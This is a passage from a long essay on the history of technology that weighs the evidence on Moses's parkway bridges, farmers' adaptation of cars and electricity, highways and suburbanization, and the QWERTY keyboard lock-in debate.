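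Many people cite Joerges as having debunked the story, and his abstract calls it "counterfactual". But in a later reply, *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) denied setting out to prove Winner wrong about the facts. He wrote that Moses's intentions played no significant role in his argument, and that he had deliberately chosen revisionist histories of Moses to argue against theories of social control. His original article gives good reasons to doubt the story, but it is not a neutral survey of the evidence.

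### What the measurements show

In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, tested Shapiro's story by measuring bridges. The Southern State Parkway, which Moses planned in 1925, followed the example of earlier parkways in Westchester County, north of the city. Those also had low bridges, so if Moses had simply copied them, the clearances should have been about the same. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that Campanella compared the 20 original structures on the Southern State with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that the Southern State's clearances were substantially lower. According to NYC Urbanism, they averaged 107.6 inches eastbound, or just under nine feet, and four were below eight feet.

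This is evidence about intent, because Shapiro's story would have been hard to believe if the heights had matched. The custom of building low bridges on parkways does not fully explain Moses's bridges, and Shapiro was right about the one part of his story that anyone can still check.

This evidence is not conclusive. A twelve-foot bus needs 144 inches of clearance. If the older bridges were also lower than that, Moses could have kept buses out just by copying them, and the extra reduction must have had some other purpose, such as saving money. We also can't tell from a bridge's height whom its builder wanted to exclude, because a planner who disliked Black visitors, one who disliked poor visitors and one who disliked buses might all build the same bridge.

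NYC Urbanism concludes that Moses probably did order low bridges to keep out lower-income and minority New Yorkers, citing the clearances, Shapiro's testimony and the veto of the railway line. It seems fair to conclude that he meant to keep buses out, but the racial motive is less certain because it depends much more on Shapiro's memory.

The measurements do not show how many people the bridges kept away. While the ban was in force, buses could not have used the parkway even if every bridge had been twenty feet high. The bridges could matter only once somebody wanted to lift the ban. By the 1960s the parkways were among the world's most congested roads, and a planner like Koppelman had reason to care whether buses could use them. The railway veto may have kept more people away than the bridges did, since a branch line would have let people reach the beach without a car or the parkway.

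To estimate the effect of the bridges, a historian would need to compare the people who visited Jones Beach with those who visited a similar beach that buses could reach by a fast road. Joerges's correspondents told him that few poor Black people went to Jones Beach even in the 1990s, when many more Black families had cars and no politician was trying to exclude them. He admits that this evidence is impressionistic. If it is true, other things must also have kept people away, perhaps including the beach's reputation.

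### Whether the bridges have effects of their own

The sociologist Steve Woolgar objected to the story on different grounds. In 1991 he complained that Winner had treated one effect of the bridges as definite, when people could dispute what the effects were. In 1999 he and Geoff Cooper called the story an urban legend that no amount of research would settle, and joked that Winner had designed bridges of his own to keep out certain arguments. They argued that artefacts are ambivalent and that what they do depends on how people interpret them.

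Historians of technology disagreed about the value of Woolgar and Cooper's work. James (2015), writing on a mailing list for historians of computing, recalled that some readers accused the pair of abandoning a researcher's duty to answer the question or keep quiet. Others agreed with them that conclusive evidence of intent is rare.

Their argument works better for some effects than for others. NYC Urbanism mentions a bus full of high-school students that hit a bridge on the Southern State Parkway, and the bus would not have fit under it however anyone interpreted the bridge. But whether low bridges kept Black families from the beach depends on fares, timetables, permits and where people felt welcome. Woolgar was right that Winner had assumed an answer to that question, but wrong if he meant that nobody could find one. Visitor records, if they exist, would be better evidence than anyone's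 interpretation of the bridges.

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist, took objects more seriously than Woolgar did but thought their power came from their links to other things. His example was an automatic door closer, which makes a door hard to use for the very small, the very old and anyone carrying packages. The people with packages are usually lower-paid employees, but a millionaire with full hands would have the same trouble. Joerges notes that Moses's bridges would likewise stop a luxury coach.

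Latour (2022), in a column for the design magazine *Domus*, described Winner as holding that technologies could embody oppression in a way that made it irreversible. Latour's own approach gives a reason to doubt the irreversibility. A low bridge keeps a family from the beach only if the family has no car, no train goes there, the buses are tall and the other roads are slow. If any of these conditions changes, the bridge becomes much less of a barrier. Car ownership had begun to change before Moses finished building. A specialist in scenic roads told Joerges that working-class Americans could buy cheap new and second-hand cars by the 1920s, so some of them could take the parkway to the beach.

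Winner answered the constructivists in 1993, writing that the black box they had opened was "still a remarkably hollow one." According to AcaWiki's *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, he complained that they explained where technologies came from but lost interest in what the technologies did to people. Because they studied the "relevant social actors" who argued over a design, they missed groups who had no part in the argument but had to live with the result. They also refused to say whether a design was good or bad, which Winner regarded as a political stance in favour of the status quo.

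The parkways illustrate his point about missing groups. A constructivist history of their design would include Moses, his engineers, the landowners and the motorists, but it could easily leave out a Harlem family that never went to Jones Beach, because that family took no part in the negotiations. Constructivists largely accepted this criticism. *The Social Construction of Technology* reports that the founders of the approach acknowledged that it had neglected social structure and joined in the criticism.

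Later writers have tried to describe the influence of objects more precisely. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) discusses a scale by Jenny Davis, on which an artefact may demand or refuse an action, or more weakly request, encourage, discourage or allow it. A low bridge refuses buses and allows cars, but on Caro's account it only discourages bus passengers from going to the beach. Much of the dispute about the bridges comes from treating that discouragement as a refusal.

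### Whether Winner's claim survives without the bridges

Winner's claim does not need the story about Moses. James points out that the bridges take up only three paragraphs of the essay and have no bearing on the argument about nuclear power, which he considers stronger. He suspects that classes keep returning to the bridges because "racist bridges" sounds outrageous to newcomers.

The argument about design is weaker without the bridges, though. Joerges regarded them as Winner's only immediately plausible example of a person deliberately building a social arrangement into an object. McCormick's machines are another example of deliberate design, but they lasted only three years, and McCormick got his way by using them against a union, not by leaving a structure that outlived him. The tomato harvester had lasting effects, but nobody intended them, and they came largely from its price.

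Of Winner's examples, the best replacement for the bridges is the one he treats most briefly, a flight of steps that keeps out a person in a wheelchair. It does so whatever the architect intended and however anyone interprets it. When the owner adds a ramp, that person can get in, while the law, the neighbourhood and the person's income all stay the same. This comparison, which the Moses story lacks, shows that a design can exclude people by itself. The more dramatic idea that a planner can fix a social order for generations through construction remains unproven. The bridges were the main evidence for it, and even if Moses intended that effect, nobody has shown that they achieved it.

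Some scholars have extended Winner's argument from bridges to software. Lucas Introna and David Wood argued in 2004 that the design of facial recognition systems includes some interests and excludes others, just as the bridges did. But Longo and Coeckelbergh point out that social media algorithms are constantly recalibrating, so they do not have politics in quite the same way as a bridge. A company can change its software overnight, which makes a harmful design easier to correct than a low bridge if the company is willing. Such changes also make the design harder to investigate, because an outsider cannot measure it decades later as they could a bridge.

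In *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, Neff (2025) asks whether Winner's essay can still be right about technology if it is wrong about Moses. She says historians largely discount its claim about Moses's intentions, but she keeps its general argument and applies it to AI. In her view, AI as companies now build it is anti-democratic because it centralises control, feeds a belief in unchecked growth, puts efficiency before accountability, and gives its owners power without public oversight.

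Neff's evidence is mostly about who owns the technology and how governments regulate it. For example, she says that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity. Competition law or public investment could change that without altering how an AI model works. Her essay therefore gives stronger support to the claim that today's AI industry concentrates power than to the claim that AI must do so. Neff appears to accept this, because she ends by calling for publicly accountable digital technologies. That call would be hopeless if AI required central control as the atomic bomb does.

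## Cars and electricity on American farms: users who changed the technology

The owner of a machine can put it to a different use, whereas drivers could not raise Moses's bridges. American farmers repurposed cars for about half a century. Many of them attacked the first cars they saw, but later they bought cars in large numbers and used them to saw wood, plough fields and wash clothes. In *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (1996), the historian Ronald Kline and the sociologist Trevor Pinch argue that farmers changed both what the car meant and what manufacturers went on to build. This is probably the strongest historical case against the view that technology controls its users.

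### Reopening a finished design

Kline and Pinch use a constructivist method that Pinch developed with Wiebe Bijker in the 1980s. It starts from relevant social groups, each made up of people who share an understanding of an artefact. Young men who rode for sport saw the high-wheeled bicycle as a daring machine, while women and older men who wanted transport saw it as a dangerous one that threw its riders over the handlebars. These differences in understanding, which the method calls interpretive flexibility, can affect design. For example, makers who had the sportsmen in mind fitted even larger wheels.

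Even after closure, when one version of a technology has prevailed, rivals may survive, as propeller planes have alongside jets, and debate over the design can reopen. Kline and Pinch thought constructivists had made closure look too final by focusing on the design stage. By 1909 carmakers had largely settled on a big car with a front engine and rear-wheel drive. If farmers could still change what such a car was, users had some power even over a finished product.

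### The devil wagon

The first motorists in the countryside were mostly rich people from the city. Their cars frightened horses, which could bolt or overturn a buggy, and ran over chickens. Many country people called the car a "devil wagon". Farm women complained that they no longer dared to drive on their own roads, and the Department of Agriculture was still receiving such complaints in 1915.

Some counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned cars, and Vermont required somebody to walk ahead of each car with a red flag. Other opponents broke the law. Farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads in 1909 and trapped thirteen cars. Elsewhere they laid glass, tacks or barbed wire, and in Minnesota they shot a chauffeur in the back. Farm men built and maintained the country roads and tended to regard them as their own.

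Kline and Pinch suggest that if these farmers had won, the car would have remained a vehicle for short city trips and railways would have kept serving the countryside. Instead, carmakers ran out of rich city customers and began to design for farmers. Ford's Model T, which came out in late 1908, was cheap, easy to repair and high enough off the ground for rutted roads. Farm leaders were also changing their minds, and that summer the National Grange, a farmers' organisation, resolved that the motor vehicle was "a permanent feature of modern life". By 1920, 30% of farm households owned a car, compared with 24% of other households.

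*The Social Construction of Technology* criticises this explanation for two reasons. Kline and Pinch write that the car's advantages became "all too clear-cut", but constructivists normally insist that advantages are open to interpretation. Kline and Pinch also say little about power, such as how well the protesters organised and how much advertising helped the industry. Both criticisms are fair, but the carmakers won partly by building a car that met the farmers' objections, which suggests that the farmers had some influence even though their campaign failed.

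### Engines, tractors and trucks

In 1903 a Kansas farmer named George Schmidt explained to readers of the *Rural New Yorker* how to run farm machinery from a car by blocking up the rear axle and running a belt from one of the driving wheels to a corn sheller, saw, pump or grinder. Other farmers used their cars as tractors, trucks and snowmobiles. A Maine man used his car in so many ways that in 1915 the tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or a piece of farm machinery.

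It is hard to know how common this was. Seven of 23 New York farm families in an oral history project recalled that they or their neighbours had adapted cars for farm work. But a 1929 survey of 538 well-to-do Minnesota farms did not mention anyone running machinery from a car, and two-thirds of those farms had a stationary petrol engine. The practice may have appealed mainly to farmers who had a car and could not afford much else.

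When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven carmakers about the practice in 1906, six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the gears that let the two driving wheels turn at different speeds on a bend. Those gears were under constant strain if one wheel spun in the air while the other stood on the ground.

Small companies began to sell kits that avoided the problem. One $35 kit took power directly from the crankshaft at the front of the car. In 1917, when the war had made farm labour and horses scarce, many kits appeared for turning a car into a tractor. Kline and Pinch count 22 companies that made them, at prices from $97.50 to $350. A typical kit had large drive wheels, a heavier axle and gears that slowed the car to about three miles an hour. The Pullford Company advertised its version until at least 1940. During the Depression it marketed the kit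 to farmers who had an old car but could not afford a tractor.

Ford at first encouraged this. Its magazines printed stories of farmers using Model Ts for chores, which suited its slogan, "the universal car". It became less supportive as it prepared to sell its own tractors and trucks. In 1916 it told dealers that they would lose their dealerships if they converted Ford cars into trucks. The next year it brought out a truck and advised dealers not to sell truck kits. Sales of the kits kept climbing, so in 1918 Ford warned owners that altering their cars would void the warranty. The tractor makers' association asked the government to ban tractor kits, though it is unclear whether the government agreed.

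By the early 1950s, farmers had stopped using their cars to plough, grind grain and carry produce to town. Kline and Pinch think better products did more than threats to end the practice. By 1940 farmers could buy mass-produced tractors with rubber tyres and a pulley for driving other machines, and federal loans helped them pay.

Kline and Pinch conclude that manufacturers developed tractors and pickup trucks partly in response to what farmers had done with their cars. That seems right, though other causes also mattered. Farmers had shown that there was a market, but manufacturers decided what to sell them. Makers of heavy petrol tractors needed a smaller product because their business had nearly collapsed in 1912, and the army's demand for trucks during the war gave manufacturers a sturdier design and the capacity to build it.

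### Electricity on the farmers' terms

Only 13% of American farms had electricity in 1930. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which lent money to local co-operatives to build power lines. By 1954, 93% of farms had electricity. Kline (2002), in *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity*, argues that there was a great deal of resistance before the Second World War, which the final figure does not show.

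Kline calls this "transformative resistance", meaning users' actions against a technology they feel others are imposing on their way of life, and the changes that result. He includes opposing the technology's arrival, declining to buy it or much of what went with it, and using it in ways its promoters had not intended.

The most dramatic opposition was to the power lines. In Monroe County, Wisconsin, a co-operative put up poles on a couple's land without permission. The husband chopped down the poles and parked the family car on the fallen wires. His wife sat in the car with a shotgun while he finished the ploughing. Most opponents simply refused to let the lines cross their fields, where poles would get in the way of their work.

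More often, families accepted the electricity but bought few appliances. The REA had lent the co-operatives their money and wanted members to use enough power to pay it back, so it sent out agricultural engineers and home economists to persuade them. New customers bought radios and irons but not much else. Kline compares them with all American homes that had electricity in 1940:

| Appliance | All homes with electricity | New REA customers |
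|---|---|---|
| Iron | 95% | 84% |
| Washing machine | 60% | 55% |
| Refrigerator | 56% | 33% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 48% | 21% |
| Electric range | 10% | 4% |

Farm women had good reasons to keep their wood or coal stoves. These stoves heated the kitchen in winter and supplied hot water for laundry, baths and dairy utensils. An electric range used about five times as much electricity as a refrigerator, and power cuts were frequent. Manufacturers responded with a combination range that burned wood or coal on one side and used electricity on the other, so a family could heat the kitchen in winter and keep it cool in summer.

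The REA also changed its approach. It negotiated discounts on plumbing and lent money for bathrooms, though only about 6% of its new customers had a flush toilet in 1941. Farmers feared electrocution, with some reason, and in 1939 the agency began a large safety programme.

Families also used the appliances in their own way. Many turned off the refrigerator in winter. Co-operatives charged a minimum monthly bill that covered a set amount of electricity. Once they had used that amount, some members went back to kerosene lamps or ironed using a neighbour's electricity.

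Kline's idea of resistance may be too broad, because a family that can't afford a refrigerator isn't necessarily resisting one. He accepts that money was a major reason for not buying, but points out that some prosperous families held back too. The customers in these surveys had also had electricity for less than two years on average, and the share with a refrigerator rose from 26% in 1938 to 42% in 1941, so a lot of what looks like refusal was probably delay. Handy-Marchello (2003), reviewing Kline's book in *Review of Consumers in the Country*, describes farmers as resisting until they found the new devices useful enough to justify the expense, which is how customers normally behave.

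The combination range is better evidence because users' habits changed the product. Farm families clearly influenced how they got electricity and what they did with it, but they had much less influence over whether they got it at all.

### What highways did to cities

Farmers could adapt their cars to do other work, such as powering a sawmill, and still come to depend on them. Early critics had feared that cars would destroy country stores, one-room schools and local churches. Kline and Pinch acknowledge that this objection eventually died out because the countryside had changed in the way the critics feared. Berger's *Farmers, Flivvers, and Family Life* describes rural social and economic life moving to larger towns. Many families benefited because the car ended their isolation and brought doctors to them faster. Berger also warns against attributing all these changes to the car, because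 radio, films and electricity arrived at about the same time. But families without a car gained little to make up for the loss of a local store.

The effect of roads on where people live is easier to measure in cities. Between 1950 and 1990, the population of American central cities, within their 1950 boundaries, fell by 17%, while metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72%. Baum-Snow (2007), in *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, estimated how much of this shift new highways caused.

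Governments may build highways where people are already moving out, so comparing cities with many highways to cities with few could mislead us about how highways affect city populations. The economist Baum-Snow therefore used a 1947 plan for a national highway network. The planners wanted to connect distant cities and serve trade and defence, and the law that called for the network did not mention local commuting. Some cities therefore got more highways in the plan because of where they were, not because their residents wanted to leave. Baum-Snow predicted the number of highways built from the number planned, which economists call an instrumental variable, and then estimated how city populations changed with the predicted number.

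He counted highways as "rays" running from the business centre to the suburbs, so a highway that passed through a city counted as two. Across 139 metropolitan areas, each ray reduced the central city's population by about 9%, so a highway through the city reduced it by about 18%. The 9% summarises several estimates that differ widely. In his main comparison, the figure was 6% when he did not use the 1947 plan and 12% when he did. He also tested whether the plan predicted population changes between 1910 and 1950, before most of the highways existed. It did not, so the planners were probably not following a decline that was already under way.

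Baum-Snow calculated that without the interstates, central cities would have grown by 8% instead of shrinking by 17%. Their share of the metropolitan population fell from 48% in 1950 to 23% in 1990. If they had grown by 8% and total metropolitan growth had been the same, their 1990 share would have been about 30%. Highways therefore made a large difference, but Baum-Snow attributes only about a third of the cities' relative decline to them, and most of the shift to the suburbs would have happened anyway.

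Cox, Gordon and Redfearn (2008), in *Highway Penetration of Central Cities*, dispute even this. They note that households had become much smaller since 1950, so population growth of 8% would have required 40% more homes in cities that were already built up. They also doubt that suburbs needed fast roads to the centre, since fewer than a tenth of the jobs in the largest metropolitan areas were downtown by 2000. They list 42 Western European cities that lost population. The 25 without a motorway into the centre lost an average of 0.79% a year, slightly more than the 0.71% lost by the 17 that had one.

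The point about households is a good reason to doubt the exact figure, but the European comparison is weaker than it looks. Cox and colleagues measured each city from its peak population, so no city could show a gain, and they did not adjust for other differences between the cities. The comparison does show that cities can lose people without motorways, which Baum-Snow does not deny. Solar Daily's *Highway System Drives City Population Declines* (2007) quotes him as saying that decentralisation "would have probably still taken place" on a smaller scale.

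Neither study shows that anyone was constrained. A family that can move to a suburb because of a new road has gained an option, and Cox and colleagues think most people preferred to live that way. To find out whether roads also took options away, we need to look at people who did not drive.

### Living without a car

A car becomes more useful as more people own one, because roads, mechanics and parking spaces multiply. But wide streets, long blocks and car parks push destinations apart, which makes walking, cycling and public transport worse, even for people who never chose to own a car. King, Smart and Manville (2019), in *The Poverty of the Carless*, argue that this forces Americans to spend heavily on cars or risk exclusion from the economy.

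Transfers Magazine's *The Necessity of Cars* reports that the median income of American households without a car, adjusted for inflation, fell from $26,000 in 1969 to $17,000 in 2013. The median for households with a car rose from $55,000 to $62,000.

These figures do not show that going without a car made people poorer. When a better-off household buys its first car, the median income of the remaining carless households can fall even if nobody's income has. The three planners acknowledge that low incomes also prevent people from buying cars, so they compare places built in different ways. Staten Island and Manhattan share a city government and a labour market, but Staten Island has far more parking and single-family houses and no subway connection. From 1960 to 2014, the median income of carless households fell by 41% on Staten Island and more than doubled in Manhattan.

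This comparison does not fully solve the problem, because better-off people on Staten Island have more reason to buy a car and so leave the carless group. It is still informative that many Manhattan households that could afford a car do without one, while few such households do in places built around driving. Nationally, the share of poor households that owned a car rose from just under 60% in 1960 to just over 80% in 2014, although the typical price had not fallen. Some may have bought because cars had become much better, but others probably bought because they had to.

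Highways may also separate neighbours. *Urban highways are barriers to social ties* (Aiello, 2024) compared online social connections with highway maps in the 50 largest American cities. In every city, social connections were weaker between areas divided by highways, especially over short distances. This is a correlation, and some highways may have followed existing divisions.

### Whose freedom it was

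The evidence from farms and highways is compatible because it concerns different choices. A farmer with a jack and a belt could change what his car did without anyone else's agreement, but he could not keep the village store open by himself once his neighbours had started to shop in town. Farmers also stopped running machinery from their cars mainly because they could buy something better, so most of them lost little, whereas the closure of a nearby store took away an option that some people still wanted.

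Between 1920 and 1940, farmers were still buying kits to plough with their cars while rural life was moving to larger towns. These changes overlapped, so they were not two stages of one history, as Hughes's view that people shape young systems and mature systems shape people would suggest. The studies of farms and cities also cover different people, so they cannot show that the same population was first free and then constrained. A better test would follow rural families without cars through those decades and measure how far they had to travel to a shop, a school or a doctor.

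Farm men had more freedom to adapt the car than farm women did. Kline and Pinch found only one woman who had converted a car to other work, an independent farmer who used hers to pull a hay rake in 1918. Farm men regarded machinery as their business, and tinkering with the car reinforced that idea. Driving did let many women travel more freely. One Ohio woman left dinner in an insulated cooker, drove 41 miles to see her daughter and shop in Cleveland, and was home in time to serve a late supper. But some women who had been skilled with a horse and buggy never learned to drive a car, and they came to depend on men for transport.

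Poorer farm people are largely missing from this history. Kline limits his study of electricity to upper- and middle-class farm families because they were the customers the promoters wanted. Yet tenants ran 42% of American farms in 1930, and hired workers made up about a quarter of the farm labour force. Any who went without electricity may have done so for reasons unrelated to defending a way of life.

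Winner had complained that constructivists overlook groups with no voice in a design. Kline and Pinch reply that historians can look for groups they would expect to be marginalized, such as women and African Americans. They do this for women, but they concentrate on manufacturers, dealers, and the men and women of farms that had cars. They write little about the rural families who could not afford a car and had the most to lose as shops and schools moved out of reach.

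## The typewriter keyboard: lock-in and its critics

Rural families without cars had to live with their neighbours' choices, because shops moved away once enough people drove. Economists have studied a similar problem in the QWERTY keyboard, named after the first six letters of its top row. Most people who type in English use this layout, which an inventor in Milwaukee worked out in the early 1870s for a kind of typewriter that disappeared about a century ago. No law requires the layout and no company owns it, so if anything holds people to it, it is most likely the earlier choices of other users.

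If such choices can bind people who only need to move some keys, they should matter at least as much for a railway or a power grid. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls the keyboard a "paradigm case" of path dependence. A process is path dependent if early events, including accidents, affect where it ends up. One possible result is lock-in, where switching costs or the number of other users keep a technology in place even if a better one exists.

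### How QWERTY won

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, made the keyboard famous among economists with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). David begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer who applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its metal typebars hit the paper from below, where the typist could not see the text, and they jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 his backer, James Densmore, placed the manufacturing rights with Remington, the arms maker.

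Sales were poor at first, and the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival inventors soon found ways to avoid the jams altogether. Two of their machines, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was settling on QWERTY. Over the next ten years even the main manufacturers whose machines had no typebars began to offer it.

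David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Its pioneers adapted it to Remington's keyboard. David identifies three conditions that then favoured a single layout.

Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system are useful only together. An office gained little from a typewriter if it could not find anyone trained on its layout, and typists gained little from learning a layout that offices did not use.

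Economies of scale made a keyboard layout cheaper to use as more people adopted it. As offices bought QWERTY machines, beginners had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave other offices more reason to buy them. Employers rarely paid for training, because typists could take the skill to another firm, so beginners had to guess which machines they would use at work.

Typists who had memorised one layout could not easily switch to another because their training was nearly irreversible. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

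David concluded that competition had driven the industry too early into "standardization on the wrong system". His evidence that the system was wrong came from the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. He admitted that one story could not show how much of the world works this way.

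### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a market could settle on a worse technology even if everyone in it chose sensibly. He published the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), after setting out an early version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adoption of a technology raises its value to later adopters by r. When nA people have adopted A and nB have adopted B, someone who prefers B by a margin d will still choose A if r(nA − nB) exceeds d.

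Suppose that d is 10 for both kinds of adopter and r is 1. At first everyone chooses their own favourite. A's lead rises by one when someone who prefers A arrives and falls by one when someone who prefers B arrives, like a running score of coin tosses. If the lead reaches 11, a person who prefers B loses 10 by choosing A but gains 11 from its larger following. That person chooses A, which raises the lead to 12 and makes A more attractive to the next arrival, so every newcomer from then on chooses A. Likewise, if B gets 11 ahead, every later newcomer chooses B.

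A running score of coin tosses will eventually drift 11 points in one direction, so one of the technologies is certain to win all the new adopters. This takes 121 arrivals on average. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning, but a lucky early lead of five adopters raises A's chance to 73%.

The better technology can lose. Suppose that people who prefer B now prefer it by 30, while people who prefer A still prefer it by only 10. B would then be the better standard overall, because its supporters lose three times as much without it as A's supporters lose without A. A has to get 31 ahead to win, while B needs a lead of only 11, but A still wins about 26% of the time.

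Different rates of improvement can produce the same result even when chance plays no part. Suppose A is worth 10 to everybody at the start and gains 1 with each adopter, while B starts at 8 and would gain 3 with each. The first person takes A, which raises its value to 11, and nobody ever tries B. After two adoptions, B would have been worth 14 and A only 12.

Arthur contrasts this with technologies that become less attractive as more people use them. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. People then keep turning to whichever option has fewer users, so the options share the market and early accidents have no lasting effect.

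He also found that small subsidies cannot undo lock-in. If A is 50 ahead in the first example, a person who prefers B would need a payment of more than 40 to choose B, and that payment grows with every new adopter of A.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Nobody in the model owns or promotes either technology, and adopters cannot wait or coordinate. The benefits of each technology also grow without limit as more people adopt it, and Arthur notes that two technologies may share the market if those benefits level off. The model therefore shows that lock-in to an inferior technology is possible, but only historical evidence can show that it has happened.

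### The attack on the Dvorak evidence

David's claim about the "wrong system" depended on the Dvorak keyboard being better than QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that it was in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They later restated their case for a general audience in *Typing Errors*, an article in *Reason*.

Liebowitz and Margolis found that several large libraries had no copy of the Navy report that David and others relied on. They eventually got one from Dvorak International, an organisation based in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards and given 18 others more training on QWERTY. Average speed rose by 75% in the Dvorak group, from 32 to 56 words a minute, and by 28% in the QWERTY group.

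But the testers measured the groups differently. They compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak typists, but the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY typists, which counted some of the improvement as part of the starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half, so the true gain was probably around 50%. They also report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's top expert on such studies and had conducted the experiment.

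The Navy's result was implausible anyway. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, employers with large typing pools were turning down a return of about 2,200% a year. David had argued that employers would not pay for a skill that typists could take elsewhere, but at that rate even a typist who left after a month would have repaid the cost.

In January 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, announced its own experiment, and a few months later it decided to keep QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023). Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, retrained ten government typists on Dvorak. They needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then continued their training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster.

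This is good evidence that the government was right not to retrain its staff. It is weaker evidence about the layouts themselves, because all twenty typists had learned QWERTY first. A better test would randomly assign beginners to learn one layout or the other. Dvorak's own studies compared learners, but the groups were younger pupils at a university's laboratory school and students in ordinary high schools. Strong's retrained typists took a hundred hours just to regain their original speed, which supports David on one point, that the training was hard to undo.

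Other studies suggest that Dvorak has at most a small advantage. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster after 104 hours of retraining on Dvorak, though they might have improved as much with extra practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed three ergonomic studies that put Dvorak ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and considered this no clear advantage. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replies that a lead of even a few per cent would normally help a product beat its rivals, so something must have been holding Dvorak back.

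If, for example, a typist needs 100 hours to regain her old speed and is 5% faster afterwards, each hour of typing saves her about three minutes, so she has to type for about 2,000 hours to make up for the training. That is about a year of full-time typing, and with an advantage of 2.3% it would take more than two years. An employer whose typists might leave within that time has little reason to pay for retraining. David's point about portable skills is therefore convincing if Dvorak is slightly better, but not if it is as good as the Navy reported.

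Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged the idea that QWERTY had won by accident. One popular account attributes its success to Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, who won a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888 against a man using a rival machine, the Caligraph. But they found newspaper reports of many such contests, and several competitors were about as fast as McGurrin. They concluded that other keyboards had a fair chance and could not surpass QWERTY.

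The same newspapers contain some evidence against that conclusion. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not use QWERTY. McGurrin had typed 95.8 words a minute in a five-minute dictation the previous August. The tests were different, so the results do not prove that the Caligraph was faster, but they make it harder to explain QWERTY's victory by speed alone.

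Computers have removed one old obstacle to switching by letting people rearrange the keys in software with almost no expense or effort, but few have done so. This is reasonable evidence that Dvorak has no large advantage, though it might still have a small one that isn't worth weeks of practice to someone who already types.

### Markets in a laboratory

Economists can test whether markets get stuck on an inferior technology by creating small experimental ones. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had volunteers choose between competing platforms, one of which was better by design. In some runs, the inferior platform had a monopoly for the first third of the market's life. All sixty runs ended with everyone on the better platform. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) brought the result to a wider audience.

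The blog's author, the economist Tyler Cowen, thought David's theory should probably "be laid to rest". Bozzo (2009) disagreed, arguing that the experiment did not really include increasing returns in David's sense, so it was no surprise that the volunteers avoided the bad outcome.

Volunteers in the laboratory also have not spent months mastering one platform, and they do not own a machine that works only with it. The experimenters know which platform is better because they designed both, whereas experts have argued for decades about which keyboard is better. A small group can also move to a better platform much more easily than thousands of typists and offices that never meet.

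The result was also fragile. Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and got almost the same outcome. They then raised some of the payoffs for combinations of choices that players would not want to stick with. This should not have changed which platform was safer or more rewarding to agree on, but players no longer succeeded almost every time. The experiments show that an early lead does not always trap a market, which corrects the simplest versions of David's story, but they don't show how often real markets escape.

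### A layout that suited its machine

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, asked instead how well QWERTY worked on the typewriter that Sholes built. Its typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. The machine had 44 typebars, so numbers and punctuation marks could separate some of the 26 letters, but others had to sit next to each other.

Many writers say that Sholes used a list of common letter pairs to move those letters apart. Kay found that such a list would hardly have helped, because even an alphabetical keyboard would have separated the most common pairs. QWERTY was more useful in that the letters that had to be neighbours in the circle of typebars were nearly always ones that seldom occur together in English, such as F and V.

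Kay tested this by searching books for pairs of letters whose typebars were neighbours. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, QWERTY produced 146 such pairs. An alphabetical keyboard would have produced 5,599. In a later paper, Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, repeated the exercise with Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and an 1896 Remington, and included the Dvorak layout:

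| Layout | Pairs at risk of jamming | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | once in 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | once in 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | once in 14 words |

On that machine, the Dvorak layout would have created about 32 times as many opportunities for a jam as QWERTY. This counts heavily against the view that QWERTY was a poor design from the start, but it does not settle whether QWERTY was still the best choice once typewriters had changed. In 2011 Kay thought his findings supported David and Arthur, because Sholes had found an excellent solution to "a problem that no longer exists" and people had kept it anyway.

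Galbraith and Kay (2025) reach the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They searched about 600 letters and other documents belonging to Densmore and his associates. In November 1872, Densmore wrote to his stepson that he was getting used to a changed keyboard. He thought the change made little difference, though it was better "to have them all alike".

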